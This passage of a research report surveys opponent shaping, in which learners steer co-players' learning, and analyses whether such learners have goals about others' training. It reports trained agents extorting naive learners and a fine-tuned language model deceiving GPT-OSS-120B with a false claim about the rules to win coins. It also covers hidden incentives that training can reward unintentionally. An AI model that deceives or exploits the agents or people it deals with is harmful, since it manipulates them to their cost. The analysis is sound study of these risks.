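M-FOS learners cooperated with each other after training that began with naive learners, although nothing in their objective favours cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues explain such results in three steps. They used the same prisoner's dilemma, with 2 added to every payoff, and computed all gradients exactly. Their "learning-aware" players maximise their total return over many episodes while naive co-players update.

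First, learning-aware players have an incentive to extort naive learners. One learned to do so even when it began by always defecting, because its objective includes the later gains from teaching them to cooperate.

In the second step, two players that have learned extortion train against each other and end up cooperating. The algebra of extortion suggests that this happens because each player can increase its own return by giving up some of its extortion. Two extorters hold each other to the payoff of mutual defection. If one becomes more generous and cooperation starts, the other's strategy still keeps their gains over that payoff in a fixed positive ratio, so the generous player gains too.

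Third, the population must contain both naive and learning-aware players. Playing against naive learners moves learning-aware players from defection towards extortion, and playing against each other moves them from extortion towards cooperation. Players that began with unconditional defection learned to cooperate in a mixed population, but stayed in mutual defection when all were learning-aware. In that case, no player updates during the episodes over which the others plan, so none can discover that its behaviour changes what the others learn. The need for both kinds of player explains why the M-FOS schedule of gradually replacing naive learners works.

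The same explanation applies to LOLA players, which cooperate even without naive learners in the population. A LOLA player imagines a naive learner that starts from the co-player's real parameters. If it looks only a few updates ahead, the imagined learner still resembles the real co-player, so the LOLA player is in effect training against a naive learner and another shaper at once. With 20 updates of foresight, the imagined learner has moved so far from the real co-player that only the incentive to extort remains. Two such players did badly because each tried to extort the other. When Meulemans and colleagues froze one of their policies and trained a new naive learner against it, the policy extorted that learner. Longer foresight therefore helps against a naive learner but can hurt when both players have it. Adding the naive gradient to the LOLA update improved the results.

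Exact gradients are rarely available, so Meulemans and colleagues also derived COALA-PG, a version that learns from sampled play. Its main improvement is that it accounts for co-players learning from batches of games. If a naive learner updates after 100 parallel games, one move in one game changes that update by only about a hundredth, but the updated policy then plays in all 100 of the next games. A rule that follows each game separately counts the later effect in only one of them, so it underweights shaping by a factor of about 100. COALA-PG averages later returns over the whole batch and scales the current game's return down to match.

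With this correction, a recurrent network that sees all previous episodes learned to extort naive learners and to cooperate with others of its own kind, without being told which it was facing. It first taught naive learners to defect less and then exploited them towards the end, as expected of a player with only a player-level goal. When trained with M-FOS's update rule, the same network defected from the beginning, and whole populations ended up defecting.

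COALA-PG also worked in CleanUp-lite, where two players pick apples that grow faster if someone cleans a river, and can temporarily freeze each other with a beam. COALA-PG players taught naive co-players to do most of the cleaning and to use the beam less. The naive co-players still earned more than they did against players trained by the other methods. When COALA-PG players played each other, they shared the cleaning more evenly.

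### Shaping a co-player that adapts without updating

In all of these experiments the shaper influences updates to a co-player's parameters. But a network with a memory can also change its behaviour during an episode while its parameters stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. *Opponent shaping* can cover this case too. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes the co-player by an internal state η, which may be its parameters, its beliefs or anything else that determines its behaviour and changes with experience. The shaping term is then

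(effect of player 1's parameters on η)ᵀ × (effect of η on player 1's return)

LOLA is the case where η is the co-player's parameters.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, used in-context learning to get standard reinforcement learners to cooperate. Their learners are small recurrent networks that play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each learner plays half its episodes against another learner and half against a fixed strategy made of five random probabilities of cooperating. It has to work out which kind of co-player it has met from the moves alone.

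The researchers tried two learning methods. The first is a standard policy-gradient method that treats the other player as part of the environment. The second trains a network to predict moves, observations and rewards, uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead, and favours moves with higher predicted returns. Neither has a term for influencing the co-player's learning, and neither spans several episodes as M-FOS does. Learners of both kinds ended up cooperating with each other.

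Weis and colleagues then reproduced the process in stages. They first trained a learner only against the random fixed strategies, and it learned to find the best reply to each within an episode. Next they froze its parameters and trained a new learner against it. The new learner learned to extort the frozen one, because the frozen one still adapted to its opponent and cooperated more when that raised its reward. Finally, they trained two of these extorters against each other. Each drew more cooperation from the other within episodes, and their parameter updates then reinforced the change. A single network therefore fills both roles from the earlier account, as a fast learner within an episode and as a slow shaper through its updates.

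Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, the learners trained only against each other, so they did not need to adapt to a variety of strategies. In the other, they were told at the start of each episode which strategy or kind of player they faced, so they did not need to infer it. In both cases they collapsed into mutual defection, even though the players in the second experiment had more information about each other.

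The last stage was less reliable with the standard policy-gradient method. Pairs of extorters at first moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back into defection. In the extortion stage, the standard learner earned about 1.25 per round from its frozen co-player, while the predictive one earned about 0.9, less than the 1 it would have earned from mutual cooperation. The standard learner's rewards built up irregularly, which suggests that it had found weaknesses peculiar to its co-player's network, so this stage may involve more than textbook extortion.

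### A language model as the shaper

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* introduced ShapeLLM, which replaces SHAPER's hidden state with text. Each of the shaper's prompts lists the last round's moves and how often each combination of moves has occurred, for example "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". The counts carry over between episodes, so they contain some information about how the co-player has changed.

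Both players are copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a language model with about two billion parameters, and both train by PPO. A trial consists of five episodes of 20 rounds. The naive co-player updates after every episode to increase its return in that episode. The shaper updates only after the whole trial, to increase its return over all 100 rounds. The table gives average payoffs per round after training.

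| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection gives each player 1, and defecting against a cooperator yields 4. The shaper therefore defected nearly all the time while the naive learner kept cooperating. Extortion in Press and Dyson's sense could not have produced this result, because it never pushes a co-player below the payoff for mutual defection. During training, the shaper sharply reduced its cooperation, held it steady for a while, and then slowly phased out the rest. The naive learner could have guaranteed itself 1 by defecting. It probably failed to learn this because it had almost stopped trying defection and so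 got little evidence about the payoff.

In Stag Hunt, both players get 4 if they hunt stag together, but a player that hunts stag alone gets nothing. Hunting hare is safer and gives 3 or 1, depending on what the other player chooses. Nine in ten naive pairs settled on hare. Pairs with a shaper consistently hunted stag, which was also the best outcome for the shaper. The same objective produced near-total exploitation in one game and the best result for both players in Stag Hunt.

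The paper also tested a prisoner's dilemma in which the shaper alone gets 6 for mutual cooperation. The pair then cooperated, and the shaper got 5.88 while its co-player got 2.86. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs, a more obvious way to make it considerate, changes the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and its co-player defects, because the shaper's cooperation raises the sum whatever the co-player does.

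The paper tested whether the shaper's extra information could explain its success by giving one of two naive learners the counts of moves so far in the current episode. This changed nothing in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In Chicken, the informed learner's apparent advantage came from where the two learners had started. It earned 2.60 to the other's 1.38, but when different words for the co-player's moves changed its initial behaviour, it earned 1.00 to the other's 3.00. Extra observations within an episode are therefore not enough to produce shaping. Because the naive learner's counts were reset after every episode, the test doesn't show how much of the shaper's success comes from remembering earlier episodes and how much from training on the return of the whole trial.

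Shapers also succeeded against co-players that began by cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, earning at least 3.95 in each case. However, each co-player faced a new shaper trained against it, sometimes with different training settings, so the results don't show that one trained shaper could exploit a co-player it had not trained against. They also come from one small model that could answer only with a fixed word for each move, so it could not negotiate, threaten or explain itself.

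### From single words to bargaining

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* provides the best evidence on whether results from small games carry over to larger models and to conversation. It first used ordinary reinforcement learning to train models from several families on their own rewards, with each model playing against itself. Most began the prisoner's dilemma fairly cooperatively, but all became greedy, as small networks do, and lost whatever cooperative habits they had picked up from human text.

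The paper then applied Advantage Alignment to Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters. In the paper's hardest game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins each round. Each player holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages, then claim coins at the same time. They do best over many rounds if they tell the truth and the player with the winning hand takes all the coins. The table gives average rewards per round, with "greedy" for models trained on their own reward and "generous" for models trained on the sum of both players' rewards.

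| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Generous, generous | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Generous, greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, generous | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment, greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The models trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with each other and lost little to greedy co-players. They also took somewhat more than their share from generous co-players, so they had not become simply cooperative. In one game, a co-player with the losing hand claimed too many coins. The model retaliated, then cooperated again once the co-player did.

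Models trained with Advantage Alignment could also shape a learner while their own parameters stayed fixed. A new model that trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment model, with only its own reward as the objective, learned to cooperate because it could not earn more by being greedy. A new model that trained the same way against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B learned to exploit it. GPT-OSS-120B's much larger size did not prevent this, at least when it ran with little reasoning. For example, the new model said that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and claimed fewer coins.

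Training was fragile, and two of eight Qwen runs ended in greedy play. All runs did when the shaping term was removed. In a second bargaining game, which had no messages between players, models also became greedy if they trained only against their current selves instead of a mixture that included earlier versions. Three runs with another model, Olmo3 7B, broke down after about 400 updates and began to produce malformed text, although the researchers had not adjusted the settings for that model. Training also used the other player's advantages, which an independent developer would not normally have, but the finished model needs only what a player can see.

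The tendency towards greed and the value of reciprocity have therefore carried over to language models of moderate size in two-player games. There is weaker evidence that models which adapt only in context extort each other. Weis and colleagues argue that large language models should be well suited to this, since they already learn in context and train on varied material, but the networks they tested had a memory of just 128 numbers and played a single game. GPT-OSS-120B was exploited in the same setup as their second stage, in which a new learner trains against a frozen model that responds to what it sees. But a false claim that works afresh in each round would explain that result, even if the learner did not shape how the larger model adapts over the game.

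## Deciding what a shaping learner's goal is and where it sits

Every successful shaper changes what its co-player learns. Whether it also has a goal about that learning depends on what such a goal would be, because the phrase can express three different claims:

1. The learner values a certain change in its co-player for its own sake.
2. The co-player's update appears inside the learner's objective.
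3. The learner changes its co-player as a means to something else.

This division is new to this report, as are the calculations below with the two-number game and the tandem. LOLA fits the second claim because its objective is V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). It also fits the third, because its shaping term disappears if the co-player's parameters have no effect on LOLA's return. M-FOS fits both less visibly, since the co-player's learning enters its objective only through the policies M-FOS has to face. Neither method's objective fits the first claim.

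### Telling an end from a means

Watching a learner play may not reveal whether it values a change in its co-player for its own sake. In the two-number game, player 1's return is y − x²/2, a naive player 2 moves y by η(x − y) at each update, and a LOLA player 1 settles at x = η. Now imagine a different player 1, the "pusher". It pays the same cost for x and gains nothing from y itself, but it values each unit by which y rises at the next update as much as the LOLA player values a unit of y. The pusher's objective is

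η(x − y) − x²/2

The LOLA player's objective is the same expression plus the current value of y, which x does not affect until player 2 updates. Both objectives have the slope η − x, so with η = 0.1 both players settle at x = 0.1, and no one could distinguish them from a record of their play in this game.

The difference appears when the game changes and both players' formulas take the change into account.

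| Change to the game | LOLA player's x | Pusher's x |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| y no longer affects player 1's return | 0 | 0.1 |
| The same, and player 2 learns twice as fast | 0 | 0.2 |
| Player 2's learning no longer depends on x | 0 | 0 |

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a general test of this kind. In its example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right, with cheese usually on the right. The mouse sometimes slips and ends up on the side it didn't choose. If the ice became so slippery that this usually happened, a mouse that knew this would choose left to end up on the right. But if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would stop adjusting its choice to how slippery the ice was. The mouse's goal is therefore the cheese, with its position only a means of getting it.

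In their formal version, an agent values a variable for its own sake if it meets two conditions. First, the agent still adapts to changes in how the variable comes about when all the variable's further effects are cut off. Second, it stops adapting when its own action has no effects. The pusher meets both conditions with respect to y. The LOLA player fails the first, because the speed of player 2's learning makes no difference to that player once y is worthless.

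Stopping the co-player's learning is a less decisive test of whether a shaper also values changing its co-player. SHAPER switched to the best reply when its co-player stopped learning, but a shaper that valued such change would also have had no reason to keep trying once it was impossible. LOLA keeps steering a co-player that has stopped learning, and an observer could mistake that error for a goal. A better test leaves the co-player's learning intact and removes the shaper's gain from it.

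### Learners rewarded for what others do

The first kind of goal is most likely to be found in a learner whose reward depends on what others come to do. The Good Shepherd, which competed with SHAPER in the experiments above, is such a learner in one of its two original settings. In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) trained a "mechanism" whose policy stayed fixed while "participants" learned by gradient steps. An outer loop then adjusted the mechanism to raise its total return over the participants' whole course of learning. The mechanism maximised its own payoff in twelve matrix games, as M-FOS does, and the participants' average welfare in a resource game.

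In the resource game, four participants each have an endowment and decide what fraction to put into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor of 1.6, and the mechanism decides how to divide it. If it divides the pool equally, a participant gets back only 0.4 for each unit contributed, so it does best to contribute nothing. Since the mechanism always pays out the whole pool, the division itself drops out of the average:

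average welfare = (total endowments + 0.6 × total contributions) / 4

The mechanism's reward therefore depends only on how much the others learn to contribute. Balaguer and colleagues also tested it with people, in 236 groups whose members had endowments of 1.0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Average welfare in these groups can range from 0.55 to 0.88. Over ten rounds, the trained mechanism did better than the other rules for dividing the pool, as it had with artificial learners. The human evidence is somewhat weaker than the number of groups suggests, because the researchers had to discard 39% of the responses after participants dropped out.

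Even this mechanism encourages contributions only as a means of raising average welfare. If the pool did not grow, average welfare would be the same whatever anyone contributed, and training in that game would not reward the mechanism for encouraging contributions. Its goal is other players' welfare, which goes beyond a player's usual selfish goal but is still about results in the game. Changes in the participants' parameters matter only because they affect those results.

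Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, gave a shaper a more direct way to influence other learners. Each agent has an ordinary policy and an incentive function that rewards other agents for their actions. In a two-player version of their Escape Room game, one player must take a penalty of 1 to pull a lever before the other can leave through a door and receive a reward of 10. Neither would pull the lever without an incentive, but a reward of 2 from the player at the door makes pulling it worthwhile. Adding a "give reward" action to a standard learner did not work well, because the reward given changes the recipient's behaviour only after many updates, usually in later episodes.

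Yang and colleagues therefore let the recipients update first and then adjust the incentive function to raise

(the giver's own return after the recipients' updates) − α × (incentives paid)

where α sets how much the payments count. The gradient of the first part multiplies the effect of the incentives on each recipient's update by the effect of that update on the giver's return. If the recipients' behaviour doesn't affect the giver, only the cost remains and the giver learns to pay nothing.

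LOLA influences a co-player's learning only through its own behaviour in the game, whereas these agents set part of the reward that the co-player learns to maximise. They intervene in another agent's training more directly than any other shaper described here, but under their objective that training is only a means to an end. How directly a learner intervenes in another's training is therefore weak evidence of whether it values the result for its own sake.

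Designers can create a goal of the first kind by accident. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. A designer who cared about welfare in the resource game might reward the mechanism directly for contributions. As long as the pool grew, the mechanism would have the same preferences as one rewarded for welfare. But if the pool shrank, it would still teach people to contribute, even though every contribution would make the group poorer.

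### What carries the goal

An objective guides training, but people use the trained system, which may not have the same goal. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A thermostat doesn't meet this definition, because if someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would keep operating it as before. But its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. For the same reason, they count the training process of a reinforcement learner as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

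By this standard, LOLA's goal belongs mainly to its update rule. The rule recomputes its derivatives at every step, so it steers the co-player differently if the payoffs change. After training in the prisoner's dilemma, only five probabilities remain, often those of tit-for-tat, which a person could have written down without any training. These probabilities may still influence a new learner, but they stay the same even if that influence starts to lower the agent's payoff. Part of the goal also belongs to the builder, who wrote in the assumption about how the co-player learns and would have to edit it if the co-player learned differently.

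In M-FOS, a learned meta-policy steers the other agent's learning. It continues to do so after its own training has finished, by choosing a new policy for each episode. Its ability to adapt to different opponents depends on its training, and the version trained only on naive learners had no good strategy against LOLA.

Looking at only one part of a learner can hide its goal. Kenton and colleagues give the example of an actor-critic learner, in which a critic predicts the reward of each action and an actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward. The critic's objective is to predict accurately, and the actor's is to follow the critic. Someone who modelled only the critic as an agent would conclude that the system doesn't try to influence its rewards, although the two parts together do. In the Coin Game, M-FOS is also divided, into a meta-policy and an inner network that plays each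 episode. An observer who studied only the inner network could miss the steering between episodes.

The in-context learners of Weis and colleagues have the most shaping ability in the acting network itself. Weight updates teach the network to extort a co-player that adapts within an episode. Afterwards, the network can observe the co-player's moves and steer its adaptation with no further training. Because the network still changes its behaviour in response to the co-player when its weights are frozen, it can pass the test that Kenton and colleagues expect most frozen policies to fail, within the range of situations it trained for.

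| Learner | What the objective values for itself | What adapts during training | What can still steer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Own return | The policy, by a rule with a built-in model of the co-player | A fixed policy |
| M-FOS | Own total return over many episodes | The meta-policy | The meta-policy, between episodes |
| Incentive-giving agents | Own return, less the cost of incentives | The incentive function and the policy | A fixed rule for paying others |
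| The Good Shepherd in the resource game | Participants' average welfare | The rule for dividing the pool | That rule, now fixed |
| In-context learners | Own return in the episode | The network's weights | The acting network, within an episode |

The second column lists what the objective rewards, but the trained network may have a different goal. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes success metrics, which determine how a system learns, from target states, which it acts to bring about. Learning and acting are separate processes, since an agent whose training has ended still chooses actions but no longer learns from feedback. The post also discusses Alex Turner's argument that reward is not the optimisation target. On this view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so a network can earn a lot of reward without having reward as its goal.

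This matters for shapers because their rewards regularly coincide with changes in another agent. Suppose that in every training game M-FOS scored well exactly when its co-player became more cooperative. Training would then reinforce two aims equally, getting a high return and making the co-player cooperative, and the network might end up with either. If it ended up with the second, it would pursue the co-player's change as an end, although under the training objective that change was only a means to a high return. There is no direct evidence that this has happened in any shaper. But M-FOS cooperated with LOLA when trained by one method and exploited it when trained by another, so the objective does not fully determine how the trained learner turns out.

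### One update, two descriptions

Player 2's update is part of both player 2's training and player 1's environment. The meta-game makes this explicit by treating the co-player's learning rule as the transition function, the role played by the laws of motion in an ordinary control problem. "M-FOS steers its co-player's training" and "M-FOS acts on its environment" can therefore describe the same event.

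A player-level goal is still distinct from a goal over the training dynamics, because describing what a learner acts on doesn't settle what it values. The LOLA player and the pusher both act on player 2's training, but only the pusher values the effect for its own sake.

A poor choice of variables can still make a means look like an end. Kenton and colleagues note that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on which variables the model includes. If a model leaves out what an agent values but includes its causes, the method labels those causes as the agent's utilities. Suppose someone logs both players' parameters during LOLA training but not their payoffs. Player 1 will appear to adapt to anything that affects player 2's parameters, and no later variable in the log will explain why. Player 1 will therefore appear to have a goal over the training dynamics, because the log omits the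 payoffs.

Leaving out the updates causes the opposite error. In one example from *Discovering Agents*, the first agent's choice affects only the second agent's utility, while the second agent's choice affects the first agent's utility. The first agent can influence its own utility only because the second agent's decision rule responds to the first agent's decision rule. The method assumes that agents don't use this route, so it wrongly classifies the first agent as a non-agent. Kenton and colleagues leave open which learners would come to exploit such a route.

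Shapers do this. If x carries no penalty in the two-number game, player 1's return is y. A naive player 1 has a slope of zero and never changes x, whereas a LOLA player 1 has a slope of η and raises x at every update without limit, so all of its behaviour is shaping. A model of a single episode, with each player's policy in the background, cannot explain this behaviour. If the model includes player 2's next policy as an ordinary variable, as the meta-game does, x affects player 1's return by changing the next y. The causal definition can therefore handle shaping, but only in a model that treats learning as part of the world.

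### One shaper and two

Even if each player has only a player-level goal, their joint training might still have a goal of its own. With one shaper and one naive learner, the joint training largely serves the shaper. In the two-number game, if player 1 has unlimited foresight, it settles at x = 1, y follows it to 1, and each player gets 0.5.

Suppose player 2 now also loses 2 for each unit of x. This doesn't change the slope of its return in y, so y still follows x and player 1 still chooses x = 1. Player 2's return falls to −1.5, and nothing in either player's training corrects this. If instead player 1 also loses 2 for each unit of y, it moves to x = −1, y follows, and player 1 gets 0.5 again. The joint process adjusts to protect player 1's interests, but it responds to player 2's interests only where they affect how player 2 learns.

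The process finds the best point for player 1 among those where player 2 has no reason to change y. Player 1 would do better in the original game if y kept rising while x stayed at 0, but y stops at player 2's best reply, so the pair doesn't fully maximise player 1's return.

Shaping also does not give the two players a common function to climb. If player 1 uses LOLA and both players have the same learning rate, their joint update is proportional to (η − x, x − y). Shaping only adds the constant η, so the matrix of derivatives is the same as for two naive learners. That matrix is not symmetric, so the update is not the gradient of any function.

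The tandem game shows that a common function would not settle the matter anyway. If s = x + y and both players use the version of LOLA with both terms, each player's slope is 2(1 − 4α)s − 2(1 − 2α). Since the two slopes are always equal, the pair steadily lowers the single function

(1 − 4α)s² − 2(1 − 2α)s

With α = 0.1, this function is lowest at s = 4/3, so joint training moves toward that point and away from what either player wants. Both players do worse there than naive learners would, and their combined loss is lowest at s = 1/2.

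A goal should stay the same when only the way of pursuing it changes. It would therefore be a mistake to call this joint function the pair's goal, because it contains the step size α, which affects nobody's payoff. Making the players learn more slowly moves the supposed goal towards s = 1, but leaves their individual loss functions unchanged.

Two shapers can also do very well together, as pairs of M-FOS learners did in the prisoner's dilemma, but that result depended on training that began with naive co-players. Shaping does not by itself give the joint process a goal, whether selfish or benevolent, so a builder has to ask separately what each combination of learners tends to produce.

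### Which paths a learner optimises through

*Partial Agency* (Demski, 2019) distinguishes two paths by which a player's strategy can affect its payoff, the direct effects of its actions and other players' responses to the strategy itself. In a Nash equilibrium, each player maximises its payoff along the first path and ignores the second. Demski compares this to a stop-gradient and calls an agent "partial" if it optimises its results along some paths but not others.

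The two-number game fits this account well. Raising x has a direct cost, but it also eventually raises y by the same amount. If a player counts a share s of that eventual response, its slope is s − x and it settles at x = s. With η = 0.1, the share is 0 for a naive learner or a LookAhead player, 0.1 for LOLA, and 1 for a player with unlimited foresight. All of them value y and dislike the cost of x to the same degree, and they differ only in how much of y's response they count.

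On this account, a shaper is a player with one restriction removed, and it needs no additional goal. The naive learner is the unusual case, because it ignores the effect it always has on other agents' learning. Demski suggests that learning nevertheless produces agents that ignore this effect by default, since learning depends on repeated episodes and usually gives no credit for effects beyond the current one.

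The same idea applies to whether a shaper would steer its own future updates. In a sense, M-FOS already does, because its action in the meta-game is its own next policy. But the outer training that changes the meta-policy scores each course of learning separately and then starts again with new players. M-FOS therefore gets no credit for influencing how later outer updates change it, just as a naive learner gets no credit for influencing player 2's learning.

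A closed path in the training rule does not guarantee indifference in the trained system. Demski illustrates this with a network that learns to predict, in which one part gives a slightly worse answer now to make later questions easier. Only that part is penalised for the worse answer, but other parts share the benefit, so training tends to remove it. This protection may fail if a single planning process inside the network controls its behaviour, because the structure that is penalised then also gets the benefit. A system could also behave short-sightedly in training while having longer-term aims.

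Weis and colleagues' experiments show that a learner can be rewarded for shaping its co-player without anyone intending it. Their standard learner has no term for shaping, but when the co-player adapts within the episode, the effects of shaping come soon enough for ordinary reinforcement to reward it. Blocking the gradient through other players' parameters does not prevent this.

*Partial Agency* does not address where along the path an agent's goal lies. The pusher and the LOLA player optimise through the same path to the same extent, but one of them values what happens partway along it. Demski also admits that the division into partial and full agents is crude, since declining to interfere with one's own reward is hardly a defect of agency. The account explains well how shaping grows out of ordinary learning, but determining what the shaping is for requires the causal test.

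### A goal or only a gradient term

This may seem to take the word "goal" too seriously. LOLA's shaping term is a product of derivatives that a program computes and adds to the learner's parameters. M-FOS's objective is a sum, and its training reinforces whatever behavior made the sum larger. On this deflationary view, neither method has goals about other agents' learning, and a complete description of the arithmetic leaves nothing to explain.

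Part of the disagreement is about what kind of fact a goal would be. In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts the realist view that having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact that an observer can only guess at, with the interpretationist view that it is more like having style or talent. His own position, which *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes, combines the two. He holds that belief is objective, but that one can detect it only by adopting a certain strategy of prediction and seeing how well it works.

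Dennett's *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) defines the intentional stance as the strategy of attributing beliefs and desires to a system and predicting that it will do what would be rational given them. Any system whose behaviour one can predict and explain this way is an intentional system, "whatever its innards". Being made of matrices would therefore not prevent M-FOS from being one.

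The stance seems to allow too many goals. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) calls a pattern real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete listing. For example, if a picture of 900 black and white dots shows regular bars with a few errors, describing the bars and the errors takes less space than listing every dot. "Player 1 raises its own return" and "player 1 pushes y upwards" both summarise a long log of LOLA training in the two-number game, so both patterns are real by this standard. So is the pattern of naive learners driving down their combined payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, even though nobody wants that outcome.

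Kenton and colleagues object that a definition of agency based on compression cannot work for a system with only a few possible behaviours, because no description could be much shorter than the behaviour itself. The fixed extortion strategy of Press and Dyson is an example. The goal description "it wants three times its co-player's gain" predicts the long-run result well, but the strategy's four probabilities predict every move and take no more space.

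*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a stricter rule, the "unity condition", which allows attributing beliefs and desires to a system only when doing so unites episodes of its behavior that would otherwise have nothing in common. The condition was meant to exclude thermostats. It also excludes the fixed extorter and a finished tit-for-tat policy, because a single mechanical rule already accounts for everything each of them does.

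ShapeLLM, the language-model shaper, passes the test more easily. The description "it maximises its own return over the whole trial" covers both players' moves in all four games. "It makes its co-player cooperate" fits what happened in the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt, but it has no meaning in matching pennies and doesn't explain why the shaper itself defected in the prisoner's dilemma and hunted stag in Stag Hunt. Each game had a separately trained shaper, though, so the return-maximising description covers the results of one training procedure. It doesn't show that any single trained model has the goal in general.

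The deflationary view is therefore right about some cases. A gradient term alone is not a goal, and neither is a frozen list of probabilities. LOLA's formula already predicts each update, so describing LOLA as having goals is mostly a convenient summary. But we cannot tell from the formula for M-FOS's objective whether a trained M-FOS will extort, cooperate or alternate between the two, and a human reader can learn little from its weights. To predict what it would learn to do if the payoffs changed or the co-player began to learn faster, we can best describe it briefly as pursuing its own return and treating the co-player's learning as a means. That description would be false if M-FOS, trained in a game where it gained nothing from its co-player's behaviour, still gave up return to change that behaviour. It would then have a goal that its objective does not contain.

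## Testing whether a learner has an incentive to shape others

A learner may never shape its co-players because it has nothing to gain from shaping them, because its training gives it no way to discover the gain, or because it has had too little practice. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, separated these cases for a related problem, auto-induced distributional shift, in which a learner changes the data it will later receive. A news recommender, for example, can become more accurate by modelling its users better or by making them more predictable. The shift can also be welcome, as when a system that warns drivers prevents some collisions and so has fewer to predict.

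"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" defines an incentive as present if some behaviour would raise the learner's performance. The incentive is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and experience, would learn that behaviour more often than chance, and pursued if the learner behaves that way. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden. A tester can ask the same questions in the same order about a shaper, which changes its future co-players instead of its future users.

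### Whether shaping would pay

The most direct test is to write a shaper by hand and measure its payoff. In the two-number game with η = 0.1, player 1 ends up with 0.095 if it holds x at 0.1 and 0 if it treats y as fixed, so it has an incentive to shape. In the prisoner's dilemma, a tester could use one of Press and Dyson's extortion strategies. If the hand-written shaper gains nothing extra, there could still be an incentive, because a better shaper might gain something.

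*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for testing whether a learner has an incentive to control a variable. The tester draws a diagram of the variables, including the learner's decision and its utility, with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. Suppose the decision could influence one variable, X, separately from everything else. If that influence would change the learner's utility, the learner has an instrumental control incentive on X. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility.

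Take a single update of the two-number game. Player 1 chooses x, player 2 moves from y to y′ = y + η(x − y), and player 1's return is y′ − x²/2. The diagram has two paths:

- x → return (the cost of x)
- x → y′ → return (the effect of x on player 2's learning)

The second path allows an incentive to control y′. To confirm this with numbers, set x = 0.1 where it enters player 1's return directly, but let player 2 learn as if x were 1. Then y′ and player 1's return are both 0.09 higher. If the return depended on the old y instead, the second path and the incentive would disappear. A naive learner in effect uses the diagram without that path, because its gradient holds y fixed. Everitt and colleagues suggest removing a similar path for recommenders by rewarding them for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions.

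A missing path is stronger evidence than an existing one because it rules out the incentive whatever the numbers are. An existing path shows only that some numbers would create an incentive, not how strong it would be. Both conclusions depend on drawing the right arrows. A tester who doesn't know that the co-player trains on these games will leave out the arrow from x to y′ and find no incentive. A learner without an incentive may still change its co-player as a side effect.

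### Whether the training method reveals it

Krueger and colleagues built two small environments, which they call unit tests, where a learner that discovers the incentive can easily act on it. In one, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting zero for both minimizes the expected loss at the current step. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no randomness at the next step. That prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected loss now and removes the loss due to the first number's variance at the next step, so it reduces the total loss in the long run if that variance is well above 0.25.

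In the other test, a learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

In a test by Krueger and colleagues, defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward but takes 1 from the next. They set the discount factor to zero so that the learner would count only the current reward, which should lead it to defect. A learner fails the test if it mostly cooperates, because it has then found the incentive they meant to hide.

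Ordinary gradient learners passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. Every few steps, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, including their parameters, and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. The learners then often failed, even though their rewards and losses stayed the same, especially in large populations with frequent replacements.

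Part of the reason is that copying can favour a learner because of a good situation it created earlier. This happened even when the interval was a single step. In an example adapted from Krueger and colleagues, five learners all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defection and earns 0.5, and the method replaces another learner with a copy of it. At the next step the copy earns 0.5, but the original earns −0.5 because it defected at the previous step. One step later both earn −0.5, and copies of the cooperators begin to replace them.

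A learner can also fail this test without any population. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each move, again with a discount factor of zero. The learner usually repeats its last move, so it mostly cooperates after having just cooperated, which makes cooperation look better than it is. In 10 of 30 runs it kept cooperating most of the time, and much longer runs showed the same pattern. But these runs began with a cooperative state and an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without such a start, the learner always ended up defecting.

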